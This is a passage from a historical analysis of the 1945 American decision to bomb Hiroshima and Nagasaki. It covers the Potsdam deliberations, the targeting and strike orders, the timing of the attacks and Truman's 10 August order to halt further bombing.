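Stimson refused and took the matter to Truman on 22 July. Truman strongly agreed, and so did Arnold when Stimson saw him at midday. The next day Stimson cabled Harrison to ask for the names of the targets, "always excluding the particular place against which I have decided," and added that the highest authority had confirmed his decision. Harrison answered with three cities in order of choice: Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata.

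On 24 July Stimson again gave Truman his reasons for sparing Kyoto. He argued that the "wanton act" of bombing it would cause lasting bitterness and might make it impossible to reconcile the Japanese to the United States after the war, when Washington would want a friendly Japan in case of Soviet aggression in Manchuria. Truman agreed emphatically. This argument about the postwar balance of power could have applied to some extent to any Japanese city, but Stimson used it only for Kyoto.

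The planners added Nagasaki to the target list between Harrison's cable of 23 July and the final order of 25 July. They had been working with four possible targets, so Nagasaki probably took the place they had wanted for Kyoto. The published telegrams contain no explanation for the choice. The Target Committee had considered Nagasaki in the spring but had not recommended it. There is no sign that Stimson and Truman discussed Nagasaki, which the second bomb destroyed, with anything like the care they gave to Kyoto.

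Truman wrote in his private diary on 25 July that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" rather than at women and children (DocsTeach, National Archives, 1945). He added that the United States could not drop it on the old capital, Kyoto, or the new one, Tokyo, and that the target would be "a purely military one."

This was not true of any of the four cities. Truman may have misunderstood what Stimson had told him about Kyoto, as Wellerstein believes, or he may have been deceiving himself. He had absorbed some of Groves's report, because the same entry gives the crater's width and depth. He never intended this account for publication. American Heritage's *Truman At Potsdam* describes the diary as notes scribbled on scraps of paper, which the historian Robert Ferrell helped to find among Truman's papers.

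In his diary, Truman claimed to have given Stimson an instruction about civilians, but Stimson's diary recorded only their agreement about Kyoto. The order sent to the air force on 25 July contained no instruction about civilians.

### Stalin and the date of Soviet entry

Stimson told Churchill about the test on 17 July. Churchill was delighted but "strongly inclined against any disclosure" to the Soviet Union, according to Stimson's diary entry, published by the Office of the Historian. After reading Groves's report on 22 July, he changed his mind and was inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations. Churchill, his scientific adviser Lindemann, Stimson and Bundy agreed that the Russians should at least be told that work on the bomb was under way and that the Allies intended to use it.

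Truman wrote in his memoirs that on 24 July he casually mentioned to Stalin a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and that Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. Truman did not say the weapon was atomic or propose talks about controlling it. Soviet spies had already reported on the Manhattan Project, although Burr thinks Moscow may not have known the specific plans for using the bomb. The conversation was in line with the Interim Committee's advice to mention a new weapon, but it did not fulfil many scientists' hope that telling Stalin beforehand would build trust.

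Truman still welcomed Soviet help when the conference opened. After meeting Stalin on 17 July, he wrote that the Soviet Union would join the war on 15 August and added, "Fini Japs when that comes about." By then he had received only Harrison's first short message about the test.

After the full report, Truman's advisers reconsidered whether the United States still needed the Soviet Union. Stimson asked Marshall on 23 July, at Truman's request. Burr describes Marshall as unsure, but Stimson told Truman the next morning that one could infer from Marshall's remarks that the Russians were not needed. A Stanford University timeline quotes Churchill as saying on 23 July that the United States clearly did not want Soviet participation "at the present time." It also quotes the 24 July journal entry of Walter Brown, an assistant to Byrnes, who wrote that Byrnes was "hoping for time" and believed Japan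 would surrender after the atomic bomb, leaving the Soviet Union less able to press claims against China.

Brown's journal is good evidence of what Byrnes wanted but weaker evidence about Truman, who wrote nothing so explicit in the Potsdam diary entries quoted here. The Department of Energy's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb* makes the more cautious claim that the test greatly reduced Truman's need for Soviet help.

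Whatever Truman wanted, the Soviet date cannot explain why the bomb was due in early August, because Groves had forecast that a year earlier. In his cable of 23 July, Stimson asked Harrison for dates and targets but did not ask anyone to hurry. Still, the prospect of Soviet entry on 15 August made a delay less attractive. Harrison had forecast an attack at least five days before that date, and a longer warning, or a demonstration followed by an 18-day wait for another bomb, would have used up that lead.

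### The order of 25 July

The air force asked for the strike order because, according to Burr, its senior commanders apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city without formal authorization from Marshall. On 22 July Marshall, who was at Potsdam, told General Handy in Washington to prepare a draft. Groves wrote it, and Handy cabled it to Potsdam on 24 July. Marshall replied the next day that Stimson had approved the text, and Handy signed it as acting chief of staff. *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (Handy, 1945) is addressed to Spaatz and has four numbered paragraphs.

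The first paragraph ordered the 509th to drop its "first special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki once the weather allowed the crew to aim by eye, "after about 3 August 1945." The date matched Harrison's forecast, which gave some chance that the bomb would be ready by the 3rd and a good chance on the next two days. The word "about" gave the commanders some latitude, and the order set no final date. The attack depended on the weather, not on anything the Japanese government might do. If Japan had asked for time or offered terms, someone in authority would have had to send another order to hold the bomb back.

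The paragraph also left the choice among the four cities to the forces in the Pacific. It did not specify a factory, a base or any other aiming point, although the Interim Committee had recommended on 1 June that the target be a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. It contained no instruction to spare civilians. It provided for extra aircraft to carry observers, who would record the effects from several miles away.

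Under the second paragraph, the air force was to deliver additional bombs on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff." This was a standing authorization, which permitted repeated use without a new decision each time. If the forecasts held, one uranium bomb and five implosion bombs would become available by the end of September. Spaatz would need further instructions only to attack a city outside the list. The order did not provide for a pause after the first bomb or a report to Washington before the second.

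In the third paragraph of the order, Handy reserved all discussion of the weapon for Stimson and Truman. Commanders could not issue statements without specific prior permission, and had to send any news story to the War Department for clearance. Spaatz therefore needed Washington's permission to announce an atomic attack, but not to carry out another one. Stimson followed the same rule, cabling Truman urgently on 30 July for authority to release a revised press statement. Work on the bomb was progressing so fast that the statement had to be ready by 1 August.

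According to the last paragraph, Handy was issuing the order "by direction and with the approval" of the secretary of war and the chief of staff. Spaatz was to deliver copies personally to General Douglas MacArthur and Admiral Chester Nimitz, the senior American commanders in the Pacific.

The order does not mention Truman's approval. An introductory note to the published text says that he and Stimson approved it at Potsdam. The Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* says that Truman "of course" gave the ultimate authorization. That reasonably describes his authority. His diary proves that he knew the attack was coming, but not that he read the order or considered its second paragraph. The order was not a presidential directive, but Malloy accurately calls it the closest thing to one on using the bomb.

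### The declaration of 26 July

Chiang's agreement reached the Americans on 26 July, the day they learned that Churchill had lost the British general election. According to Gosling, Truman released the Potsdam Declaration within hours in the names of the American, British and Chinese leaders. Burr notes that Truman and Churchill had not asked Stalin to sign. The Soviet Union was still officially neutral in the war against Japan.

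The declaration demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused. Under its terms, the Allies would occupy Japan, limit its sovereignty to the main islands and some smaller ones, try war criminals and remove the leaders responsible for the war. They promised to let disarmed soldiers go home and to allow peaceful industry. The occupation would end once the Japanese people had freely established a peaceful and responsible government. Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* includes the full text.

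The Potsdam Declaration did not mention the atomic bomb, so Japanese leaders could have taken its threat of destruction to mean more of the fire raids they already knew. It said the Allies would accept no delay but gave no deadline. It also did not say what would happen to the emperor.

Stimson's draft of 2 July had offered Japan a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty. TimeGhost's *Potsdam Conference (TERMINAL)* records two objections to this wording. In a message that Grew sent to Byrnes on 16 July, Cordell Hull complained that the Allies would be promising to preserve the emperor and his monarchy. On 18 July the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against the wording. They thought the emperor's devoted followers might read it as a plan to replace him with a relative, while Japanese radicals might read it as a promise to keep emperor worship.

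Stimson tried to restore the promise on 24 July. He told Truman that it might "make or mar" Japan's acceptance. Byrnes had already told Stimson that he and Truman preferred to leave it out, and Stimson conceded that it was too late to change a text that had gone to Chiang. He asked Truman to reassure the Japanese through diplomatic channels if the emperor turned out to be the only obstacle. Truman said that he had this in mind and would take care of it.

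The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, whom Burr cites, argues that Truman knew Japan would refuse without the promise and needed the refusal to justify the bomb. Truman did expect a refusal, writing on 25 July that he was sure the Japanese would not surrender, "but we will have given them the chance." That does not show that he wanted them to refuse. The Joint Chiefs had given a separate reason for dropping the clause, and intercepted messages suggested that the clause might not have been enough. An American summary of 22 July reported that the Japanese foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, had rejected his ambassador's advice to accept unconditional surrender provided only that the imperial house was preserved.

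The strike order came a day before the declaration. This timing proves little on its own, because Truman had sent the declaration to Chiang before Handy signed the order and still had at least a week to cancel the attack. It is more significant that the order did not mention Japan's answer. Truman timed the declaration to fit the bomb's schedule, but nobody made that schedule depend on Japan's response.

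### New choices and old ones

Some of the choices at Potsdam were new, while others confirmed what officials had settled before the test.

| Subject | Position before 16 July | 16 to 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Use against a Japanese city | Interim Committee recommended it on 1 June | Confirmed without a new review in the surviving papers |
| Kyoto | Stimson had removed it | Truman confirmed the removal |
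| Nagasaki | Studied in April, not recommended | Added to the list |
| First attack | Forecast for about 1 August | Ordered for after about 3 August |
| Later bombs | Neither committee said who would decide | Authorized in advance, as they became ready |
| Warning to Japan | Postponed until the conference | Timed to the readiness forecast |
| Promise about the dynasty | In Stimson's draft | Left out |
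| Telling Stalin | Interim Committee recommended it | Truman mentioned a new weapon |

Truman later remembered a more formal decision. He said that after the news of Trinity he called together Byrnes, Stimson, Marshall and other senior advisers and asked whether to use the bomb, and that the consensus was yes. In another note, he recalled much the same group coming to his office to discuss the proposed ultimatum. The subjects were related, and he may have merged several conversations. Stimson's diary entries printed with the telegrams record smaller meetings, mostly about dates, Kyoto and the warning.

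In a speech that December, Truman said he had made "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" at Potsdam. According to the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017), he had already agreed to use the bomb as soon as it was available, and his part in targeting was to support Stimson in sparing Kyoto. That is a fair account of his role in the bombing. But Truman did decide when to warn Japan and what to promise it, and on both points he overruled Stimson, who had brought him the news of the test.

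## 26 July to 14 August 1945: Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Truman's order to stop

Most of Little Boy reached Tinian on 26 July, the day Truman released the Potsdam Declaration. According to the Department of Energy's *Assembling and Delivering the Uranium Bomb*, the bomb's case and uranium projectile had left Los Alamos on 14 July in a closed black truck, with seven cars of security agents. The Army flew the parts from Albuquerque to the San Francisco area, where the cruiser Indianapolis loaded them early on 16 July and sailed almost at once. Four days after the delivery, a Japanese submarine sank the ship, and almost 900 men died.

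The uranium bomb was therefore on its way two days before Trinity, which tested the other design.

The Indianapolis carried only one of the bomb's two pieces of uranium. Los Alamos finished the other, the target piece, on 24 July. Two C-54 transport aircraft brought it and the remaining parts to Tinian on the night of 28–29 July (Gosling counts three aircraft). The team there put the uranium into the bomb on the 30th. Groves later said the bomb "could have been ready" by 31 July, according to *Victory*, a chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The Department of Energy gives the date as 1 August.

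According to Wellerstein's *Why Nagasaki?* (2013), Oppenheimer had suggested taking apart Little Boy's 64-kilogram uranium core and using it to make about half a dozen implosion bombs. The United States would have had more bombs, but presumably later, since Los Alamos would have had to make new cores. Groves refused on 19 July, three days after Trinity. He wrote that "factors beyond our control" obliged them to keep to existing schedules, but did not name those factors.

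The aircrews caused no delay. On four days between 20 and 29 July, the 509th flew small practice raids over Japan, dropping pumpkin bombs near the chosen cities but never on them. The planners wanted the crews to learn the area and the Japanese to get used to seeing a few B-29s at high altitude. The crews bombed by eye on 29 of the 38 sorties and turned back on only one.

### Suzuki's answer

Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki answered the Potsdam Declaration at a press conference on the afternoon of 28 July. He called it "nothing but a rehash of the Cairo Declaration", an Allied statement of 1943, and said the government could only "ignore it entirely" and fight on (Suzuki, 1945, *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki*, as translated by American radio monitors). The Japanese word was *mokusatsu*, literally "to kill with silence", and writers still argue over whether he meant to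 reject the declaration or only to withhold comment. His promise to fight on makes it difficult to believe he was only withholding comment.

The Japanese government was less definite in private. Togo, the foreign minister, told his ambassador in Moscow that the government was adopting "a policy of careful study", and on 2 August he cabled that it was hard to settle concrete peace terms all at once. American codebreakers read both messages, as Burr shows. Historians disagree about how Truman should have interpreted them, but neither contained an offer he could have accepted.

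Truman apparently had Suzuki's remarks in mind when he announced on 6 August that Japan's leaders had rejected the ultimatum. But the remarks did not prompt the attack. Spaatz had received his orders three days before Suzuki spoke, and the last uranium parts were already within hours of Tinian.

### The note of 31 July

On 30 July Stimson cabled Truman at Potsdam about the statement the White House would issue after the first attack. Truman replied on the back of the telegram: "suggestions approved Release when ready but not sooner than August 2."

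In his telegram, Stimson explained why he had revised the public statement and asked for authority to have the White House release it, not for permission to use the bomb (Stimson 1945, *Stimson July 30, 1945 Memorandum and Truman's Response, Front of Memorandum*, transcribed by the Truman Library). Many writers have nevertheless taken Truman's reply for the order to drop the bomb. David McCullough, in his 1992 biography of Truman, called it the moment for the final go-ahead, a reading that Not Even Past corrects. Atomic Tourism's *Atomic Snapshots* also describes the note as authorizing the attack "in effect", while acknowledging that it concerned a public statement.

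*Release When Ready* (Prologue Magazine, National Archives, 2005) says the note authorized only the statement but still calls it an "implied final approval" of the bomb's use. Truman knew what the statement was for and did not object. But if he had never replied, Spaatz would have had the same authority to attack, and the White House would have lacked only an approved announcement.

Truman probably chose 2 August because the conference was ending and he was leaving Germany that day. The date did not restrict the air force. HuffPost's *Countdown to Hiroshima, for July 31, 1945* quotes a letter of 31 July in which Stimson told Truman he had learned only the day before that the attack might come as early as 1 August, Pacific time. The 509th could therefore have destroyed a city on the 1st, a day before the White House could announce it.

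Truman later gave another date for his decision. In January 1953 he wrote to James Cate, an editor of the air force history, that he was in the middle of the Atlantic when he ordered the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Cate and his colleague accepted this and placed the final decision on 2 or 3 August.

The letter's account of Truman giving the order in mid-ocean is hard to believe. According to an Atomic Heritage Foundation timeline, officials issued no further orders after the July directive. Truman also cannot have singled out Nagasaki in mid-ocean, because Kokura was the first choice for the second bomb until the aircraft was over it. According to the same letter, he told Stalin about the test the day after the news reached Potsdam, which is about a week too early.

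Truman may not have read the July directive. Wellerstein wrote in 2020 that Truman was shown Groves's draft, but told the American Institute of Physics in an interview that he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final order.

### Waiting for the weather

Little Boy was ready on 1 August, but a typhoon was approaching Japan (Mitchell, 2013, *Countdown to Hiroshima for August 1*). The weather stayed unsuitable for four days, and the base at Tinian cabled Washington about the delay on the 3rd and 4th. General Curtis LeMay, Spaatz's chief of staff, was responsible for deciding when conditions were good enough.

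On the morning of 5 August forecasters predicted clear skies for the next day. Technicians loaded the bomb into the Enola Gay, Tibbets's B-29, which took off at 2:45 a.m. Tinian time on 6 August. Parsons, who had run the Ordnance Division at Los Alamos, put the gunpowder into the bomb about 15 minutes later. Waiting until after take-off partly addressed the Target Committee's worry about a crash, since the bomb was much safer without its powder.

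Tibbets made the final choice of city in the air. Three weather aircraft had gone ahead to Hiroshima, Kokura and Nagasaki, and at 8:15 Tinian time he heard that Hiroshima had only light cloud. The bomb exploded about 1,900 feet above the city an hour later, at 8:15 Japanese time.

### What took 21 days

The bombing of Hiroshima came 21 calendar days after the test in New Mexico, but only about 20 and a half days had elapsed, because clocks in Japan ran 15 hours ahead. The 21 days can be divided according to what was delaying the attack.

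| What the attack was waiting for | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Handy signed on 25 July, before the bomb was ready | 0 |
| Material: finishing the last uranium piece | 16 to 24 July | 8 |
| Material: getting it to Tinian | 24 to 29 July | 5 |
| Assembly and checks | 29 July to 1 August | 3 |
| Weather, including the final day of loading and flight | 1 to 6 August | 5 |

The supply of uranium accounts for 13 of the 21 days. Officials spent time on approval while Los Alamos was still finishing the bomb. If Handy had signed his order on the day of Trinity, the 509th could not have attacked any sooner. He could have signed it several days later than he did without causing a delay.

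Some of the boundaries are uncertain. Using Groves's readiness date of 31 July would count one day as waiting for weather instead of assembly. Handy's order set the attack for "after about 3 August," so the first two days of August could also count as waiting for approval. But that date came from a forecast of when the bomb would be ready, and Stimson's letter shows he thought an earlier attack was possible. The weather would have prevented an attack on those days anyway.

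The table also shows that Truman and his advisers had 16 days between the test and the bomb's readiness. They could have reviewed whether to use the bomb during that time, and the attack would not have been delayed. They spent part of it deciding whether Kyoto would be a target and settling the wording of the Potsdam Declaration.

### Counting from other dates

Trinity is only one possible starting point.

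| Starting point | Days to Hiroshima | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1944: Groves forecasts a bomb about 1 August | 219 | How far ahead he could predict production |
| 27 April: first Target Committee meeting | 101 | Detailed planning of the attack |
| 31 May: Interim Committee agrees on a target and no warning | 67 | The time from senior advice to action |
| 16 July: Trinity | 21 | The time from the first nuclear explosion to the use of a different bomb |
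| 25 July: strike order | 12 | The time from written authority to attack |
| 1 August: Little Boy is ready | 5 | Mostly bad weather |

Groves had forecast that the bomb would be ready about 1 August, and it was ready that day; the weather accounts for the whole five-day delay before the attack. Oppenheimer had given Groves the same date on 19 January, according to HNN's *Was there a Third A-Bomb?*. In a report written soon after the war, the 509th stated that Tibbets learned in early June to expect one bomb on 6 August, and that "the limiting factor was production." Tibbets can hardly have known about the typhoon in June, so the exact match with the date of the attack is luck, or perhaps hindsight.

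The 67 days are the closest measure of how long the government took to act on a decision, but they start from the advice of the Interim Committee, which had no power to decide. Counting from 6 June, when Stimson took that advice to Truman, gives 61 days. Neither figure measures how long anyone deliberated over whether to use the bomb, because officials had assumed its use since at least May 1943.

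The last parts of the bomb took four of the 12 days to arrive, and assembly and weather took up the rest, so the delay is not evidence that commanders hesitated after receiving the order.

Trinity is a more natural starting point for Fat Man, since it tested that design. The 509th dropped Fat Man on Nagasaki 24 days after the test and two days after the team on Tinian finished assembling the bomb.

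### Nagasaki under the same order

Handy's order already covered further bombs, so the second attack needed only a finished weapon and clear weather. Fat Man's plutonium core was on Tinian by 28 July and its explosives arrived on 2 August. The plan was to drop the bomb on 11 August.

Forecasters then predicted good weather for the 9th and bad weather for the next five days, according to Groves's 1962 memoir, as reprinted in Isegoria's *It was Purnell who had first advanced the belief that two bombs*. The scientists warned that saving two full days would create "a considerable measure of uncertainty", but Groves decided to take the chance. His wording implies that the date moved in two steps, which may be why Wellerstein (2020), in *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs*, gives the planned date as 10 August while CFR's *The Bombing of Nagasaki* gives the 11th.

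Wellerstein writes that officials on Tinian brought the attack forward without consulting anyone in Washington. Groves was in Washington, so his account and Wellerstein's cannot both be entirely right. Groves was writing 17 years later and liked to put himself at the centre of events, but he may well have approved a change that the staff on Tinian proposed. Truman and Stimson had no part in the change in either account.

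Stimson did meet Truman in those hours, at 10:45 on the morning of 8 August in Washington, and briefed him on the destruction of Hiroshima. Truman spoke of the "terrible responsibility" on him. They also discussed how to treat Japan and what atomic legislation to pass after the war. Burr's summary of the meeting does not mention a second attack. Bockscar, the aircraft carrying Fat Man, took off at 3:49 a.m. on 9 August Tinian time, which was 1:49 p.m. on the 8th in Washington. Truman could still have stopped the attack at that point, three hours after the meeting began, if he had known about it.

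Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman* summarizes Wellerstein's view that Truman did not know about the Nagasaki attack in advance. That is plausible, though Truman must have expected more bombs to be dropped, because he threatened Japan with a "rain of ruin from the air" in his 6 August announcement.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Truman and his advisers thought two bombings in less than a week were the most likely way to make Japan surrender. The original schedule counts against this. Little Boy was ready on 1 August and Fat Man was due on the 11th, so the attacks could have come as much as ten days apart. Bad weather delayed the first and the forecast brought the second forward, so they came three days apart. Groves was also planning for more than two bombs. On 19 July he told Oppenheimer that they would have to drop Little Boy, the first Fat Man "and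 probably a second one", and that he might need three Fat Men.

Nobody in Washington had chosen the three days between the bombs as a reasonable time for Japan to respond. The Japanese army wanted to find out what had happened at Hiroshima before deciding anything. Yoshio Nishina, a leading physicist, reported from the city on 8 August that the weapon was an atomic bomb. Japan's leaders were meeting the next morning, mainly about the Soviet declaration of war, when they heard that Nagasaki had been bombed.

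The mission went badly. Major Charles Sweeney, the pilot, waited about 45 minutes for an observation aircraft that never appeared, then made three runs over Kokura, but cloud or smoke hid the target. He was running short of fuel, partly because 600 gallons were trapped in a tank. Commander Frederick Ashworth, who was in charge of the bomb, agreed to go on to Nagasaki and to drop it by radar if necessary, contrary to the orders Sweeney had been given. At the last moment the bombardier found a gap in the cloud. Burr gives at least 39,000 immediate deaths, and Wellerstein more than 70,000.

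Without the two days that Groves gained, there might have been no second attack. *Was Nagasaki 'Necessary' or a War Crime, 80 Years Ago Today?* (oppenheimer2023, 2025) points out that 11 August was a day after Japan's first offer to surrender. Truman ordered a halt on the 10th, but the order might not have reached Tinian in time, because a bomber leaving early on the 11th would have taken off around midday on the 10th in Washington. The forecast is a stronger reason to think that a delay would have prevented the attack. If it was right, an attack that missed the 9th would have had to wait until about the 15th, well after Truman's order. Historians of the surrender disagree about whether Japan would have made its offer on the 10th without the bombing of Nagasaki.

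### The order to stop

On 10 August, while Truman and his cabinet were studying the Japanese offer, Groves (1945) told Marshall in a memorandum that the project had gained four days in manufacturing the next bomb and expected to ship the last parts from New Mexico on 12 or 13 August. He wrote that the bomb should be ready for the first suitable weather after the 17th or 18th, instead of the 24th. Groves did not ask whether to use it, and under Handy's order he did not need to.

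Marshall wrote underneath: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." From 10 August the air force therefore needed Truman's approval to drop another bomb, whereas before it could drop each new one unless someone intervened. Truman reversed the standing authorization of 25 July after 16 days, within about a day of the second attack, and he could have done so at any time during that period.

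Truman explained at a cabinet meeting that day why he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, now secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people "too horrible" and disliked the idea of killing "all those kids." Barton Bernstein, cited by Burr, takes this as a sign that Truman had belatedly understood that his targets were not purely military.

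Other historians think Truman feared that another bomb would disrupt the surrender talks, and Wellerstein suggests that he also wanted to regain control over a weapon the military had come to regard as its own. These motives are compatible. Wallace's diary is the best evidence that Truman was horrified by the killing, since Wallace was writing at the time and had no obvious reason to invent Truman's remark. The timing fits a concern for the talks just as well, because Truman acted on the day Japan made its offer, not after Hiroshima.

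The order stopped the use of bombs but not their production. On 11 August Groves told Oppenheimer not to ship the next plutonium core. In the same conversation, Oppenheimer reported progress on a bomb that would use both plutonium and uranium and allow faster production.

Groves later claimed some credit for the pause. According to his account in the Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023), he recommended holding back the shipment to give Japan time, and Marshall agreed to wait until noon on 13 August. When the deadline passed without news, Groves could not reach Marshall or Stimson, so he told Handy he would exceed his instructions and keep the core in New Mexico.

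Wellerstein is sceptical, because documents from those days show Groves doing all he could to get the bomb ready and joining other generals in pressing for its use. Groves probably did hold the core back, since it never left New Mexico. But Truman had already forbidden the bomb's use, so the delay did not prevent an attack.

### 14 August

The generals kept planning as if the pause might end. On 10 August Spaatz recommended Tokyo as the next target. The city was already badly burned, but he thought the effect on government officials there now mattered more than the amount of destruction. On 12 August Army intelligence advised that if Japan kept fighting, atomic bombs would "not have a decisive effect in the next 30 days."

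On 13 August General John Hull, one of Marshall's planners, telephoned Colonel Seeman, Groves's assistant. Seeman said the third bomb was ready to ship and waiting for an order. Hull asked whether the Army should drop the bombs as they became available or save them for the invasion, when it might have about a dozen. He leaned towards targets that would help the landings, such as troops, rather than industry or morale. Nuclear Secrecy's *The Third Shot and Beyond* (2012) presents the call as evidence that most people then did not know how many bombs would be enough, although some thought two would be. Also on 13 August, Stimson indicated that shipments to Tinian should perhaps resume.

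By 14 August Japan had still not accepted the American reply to its offer. Spaatz asked again, "with utmost urgency", for the third bomb to be sent to Tinian for use on Tokyo, and Groves heard that a decision would come the next day. Around midday Truman met British representatives. John Balfour, the minister at the British embassy, reported to London that Truman had said "sadly" that he now had no alternative but to order an atomic attack on Tokyo.

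Three weeks earlier Truman had written in his diary that he could not drop the bomb on Tokyo. Balfour's telegram shows that Truman, though horrified at the thought of killing another 100,000 people, had not ruled it out. But it is evidence only of what he was considering, not of an order. He may also have been speaking partly for effect, since he was talking to an ally while he waited for Japan's answer.

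Truman could not have carried out such an attack quickly. The National Security Archive thinks he may not have known that the next bomb was still about a week from use. By Groves's schedule, it would take about five days to get the core from New Mexico to Tinian and ready for use, so the earliest likely date was around 19 August, depending on the weather. News of Japan's surrender reached Washington a few hours after the conversation, before Truman had given any order.

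## Why wartime conditions made the commitment fast

The 21 days between Trinity and Hiroshima were spent on production, transport, assembly and waiting for suitable weather, and nobody delayed the attack to make a decision. The war made production faster. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) reports that the United States spent $15 million in the three years before it fully committed to the project and $1.8 billion in the three years after. He attributes the almost simultaneous completion of two different designs partly to a strict timetable that required the bombs to be ready before the war ended.

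Even after it had a bomb, the US government could have spent weeks or months debating whether to drop it. Some wartime conditions removed steps that such a debate would have required, while others made waiting look harmful or kept objections few and weak.

### Steps that nobody had to take

The United States had been at war with Japan since December 1941, so Truman did not have to choose an enemy or ask Congress for permission to attack a Japanese city. American bombers were already attacking Japanese cities, and officials wrote about the atomic bomb as one more weapon in this campaign. *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (Bernstein, 1995) reports that Roosevelt's advisers often wrote "after it is used" or "when it is used", and never "if it is used." Admiral Nimitz had a similar attitude when a courier told him about the bomb early in 1945. American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision* quotes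 him as asking "Can't we get one sooner?" after replying that this sounded fine but it was only February.

The war also kept the project going after its original purpose had disappeared. It had begun as a race with Germany, which surrendered in May. Bernstein found only one high official in Washington, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson, who asked whether this might change the plans for Japan. In peacetime, the government would probably have reviewed a weapon project once the threat that justified it had ended.

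But being at war only gave the United States the authority to attack. That authority also covered weapons it held back throughout the war, so it cannot explain why officials wanted to use the atomic bomb without delay.

Marshall also removed steps by leaving the attack plan to Groves. In his interview with Freed, Groves recalled suggesting to Marshall early in 1945 that two general staff officers begin planning the attack. Marshall asked whether there was any reason Groves could not do it himself, and Groves said he received no other instructions about making the plan. Groves thought Marshall wanted to avoid letting more people in on the secret and expected that one man would finish the plan with less argument. The finished plan took about ten minutes to read and included a map of Japan cut from an old magazine.

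Groves said the plan also contained a one-page draft of the attack order, which he discussed with Stimson and Marshall and then set aside until he could fill in the date. He said this about 18 years later, and the messages between Washington and Potsdam deal only with the draft of late July. If he remembered correctly, a draft of the order existed nearly seven weeks before the Trinity test.

Delegation probably did more to speed up the bombing of Nagasaki than that of Hiroshima. Stimson and Marshall approved the order for the first attack before the bomb was ready, so keeping the decision in Washington would not have delayed it. The second attack went ahead under the standing authorization while officials in Washington were still absorbing the news of the first. Civilians still had control, however. Groves told Freed that if Truman had said no, "that would have ended it." Stimson had taken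 Kyoto off the target list, and Truman stopped the bombing on 10 August with a single instruction.

### The price of waiting

The battle for Okinawa showed Truman and his advisers how many casualties further fighting might bring. The National WWII Museum's *Okinawa* gives 49,151 American casualties, with 12,520 killed or missing and 36,631 wounded. The U.S. Army's *Okinawa* gives 75,362. The difference equals the 26,211 non-battle casualties that *Appendix C* of the Army's history of the campaign lists for the Tenth Army. The appendix counts 4,907 Navy dead, more than in either the Army or the Marines. More than 240,000 people died in the battle, most of them Japanese soldiers and Okinawan civilians.

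Truman was thinking about these losses. According to American Heritage, he wrote in his diary on June 17 that choosing between an invasion and a campaign of bombing and blockade was his "hardest decision to date." He told his military chiefs the next day that he had hoped to prevent "an Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other."

Estimates of casualties from an invasion varied widely. Staff planners predicted about 40,000 dead and 150,000 wounded in the two planned landings, but American Heritage reports that senior officers removed these figures before they reached Truman. By early August, intercepted messages showed 560,000 Japanese troops in southern Kyushu, more than the 350,000 Marshall had assumed in June. A medical report of 31 July allowed for as many as 394,859 casualties on Kyushu, not counting men killed outright. Bernstein puts expected American deaths there at about 25,000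 and denies that any American leader at the time thought the bomb would save half a million lives.

All these deaths would have come after the landing planned for 1 November. They were a reason to use the bomb before then, but not a reason to use it on 6 August rather than three weeks later.

Daily losses were a reason to hurry in August. On Okinawa, about 150 Americans had died or gone missing each day. The rate was lower after the battle ended in June, but Groves said he could not have faced the families of men killed "after we could have stopped the war." This was a strong argument for anyone who believed the bomb would end the war. But Stimson and Truman had put off new surrender terms in May and June, while men were dying on Okinawa, so the losses evidently did not make them hurry every step that might have ended the war sooner. They may have found it easier to postpone an offer than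 to leave a finished weapon unused. The approach of Soviet entry into the war made delay even less attractive.

The project's cost created a different pressure. On 28 December 1942, according to Gosling, Roosevelt approved construction that grew into an investment of more than $2 billion, although the report he had itemized only half a billion. Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, and on 25 February 1945 Patterson (1945) warned Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* of "growing restlessness and impatience" among them. By then the project employed about 120,000 people.

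Patterson had told a House subcommittee two weeks earlier that the project had spent $1.2 billion, and had declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but a congressman named Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of the costs. He also suggested that two senators and two congressmen, chosen for their discretion, might visit the main plants.

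Byrnes warned Roosevelt early in 1945 that the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed. Bernstein also quotes a War Department report predicting that Congress would investigate nothing else if the project failed, but that there would be no investigation if it succeeded. Groves told Freed that, months before the attack, he had said the government had to use the bomb because people would otherwise ask why it had spent all that money. He expected that a congressional hearing would reveal when the bomb could have been dropped, and that mothers whose sons had died after that date would blame the president.

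The project's cost could add to the hurry, because the government could justify the bomb as a way to shorten the war only by using it before the war ended. But Byrnes and the War Department had worried that the bomb would not work, and the Trinity test showed that it did. Engel's argument with Patterson was largely about land, housing and roads.

The evidence of concern about the spending is weakest for Truman. As a senator he had tried to investigate the project, and in March 1944 Stimson called him "a nuisance and pretty untrustworthy" in his diary. Yet Groves, quoted by Wellerstein, said that at the briefing on 25 April 1945 Truman "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent." The men who had hidden the spending had good reason to fear questions about it, but Truman could have blamed them and Roosevelt.

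### Why so few people objected

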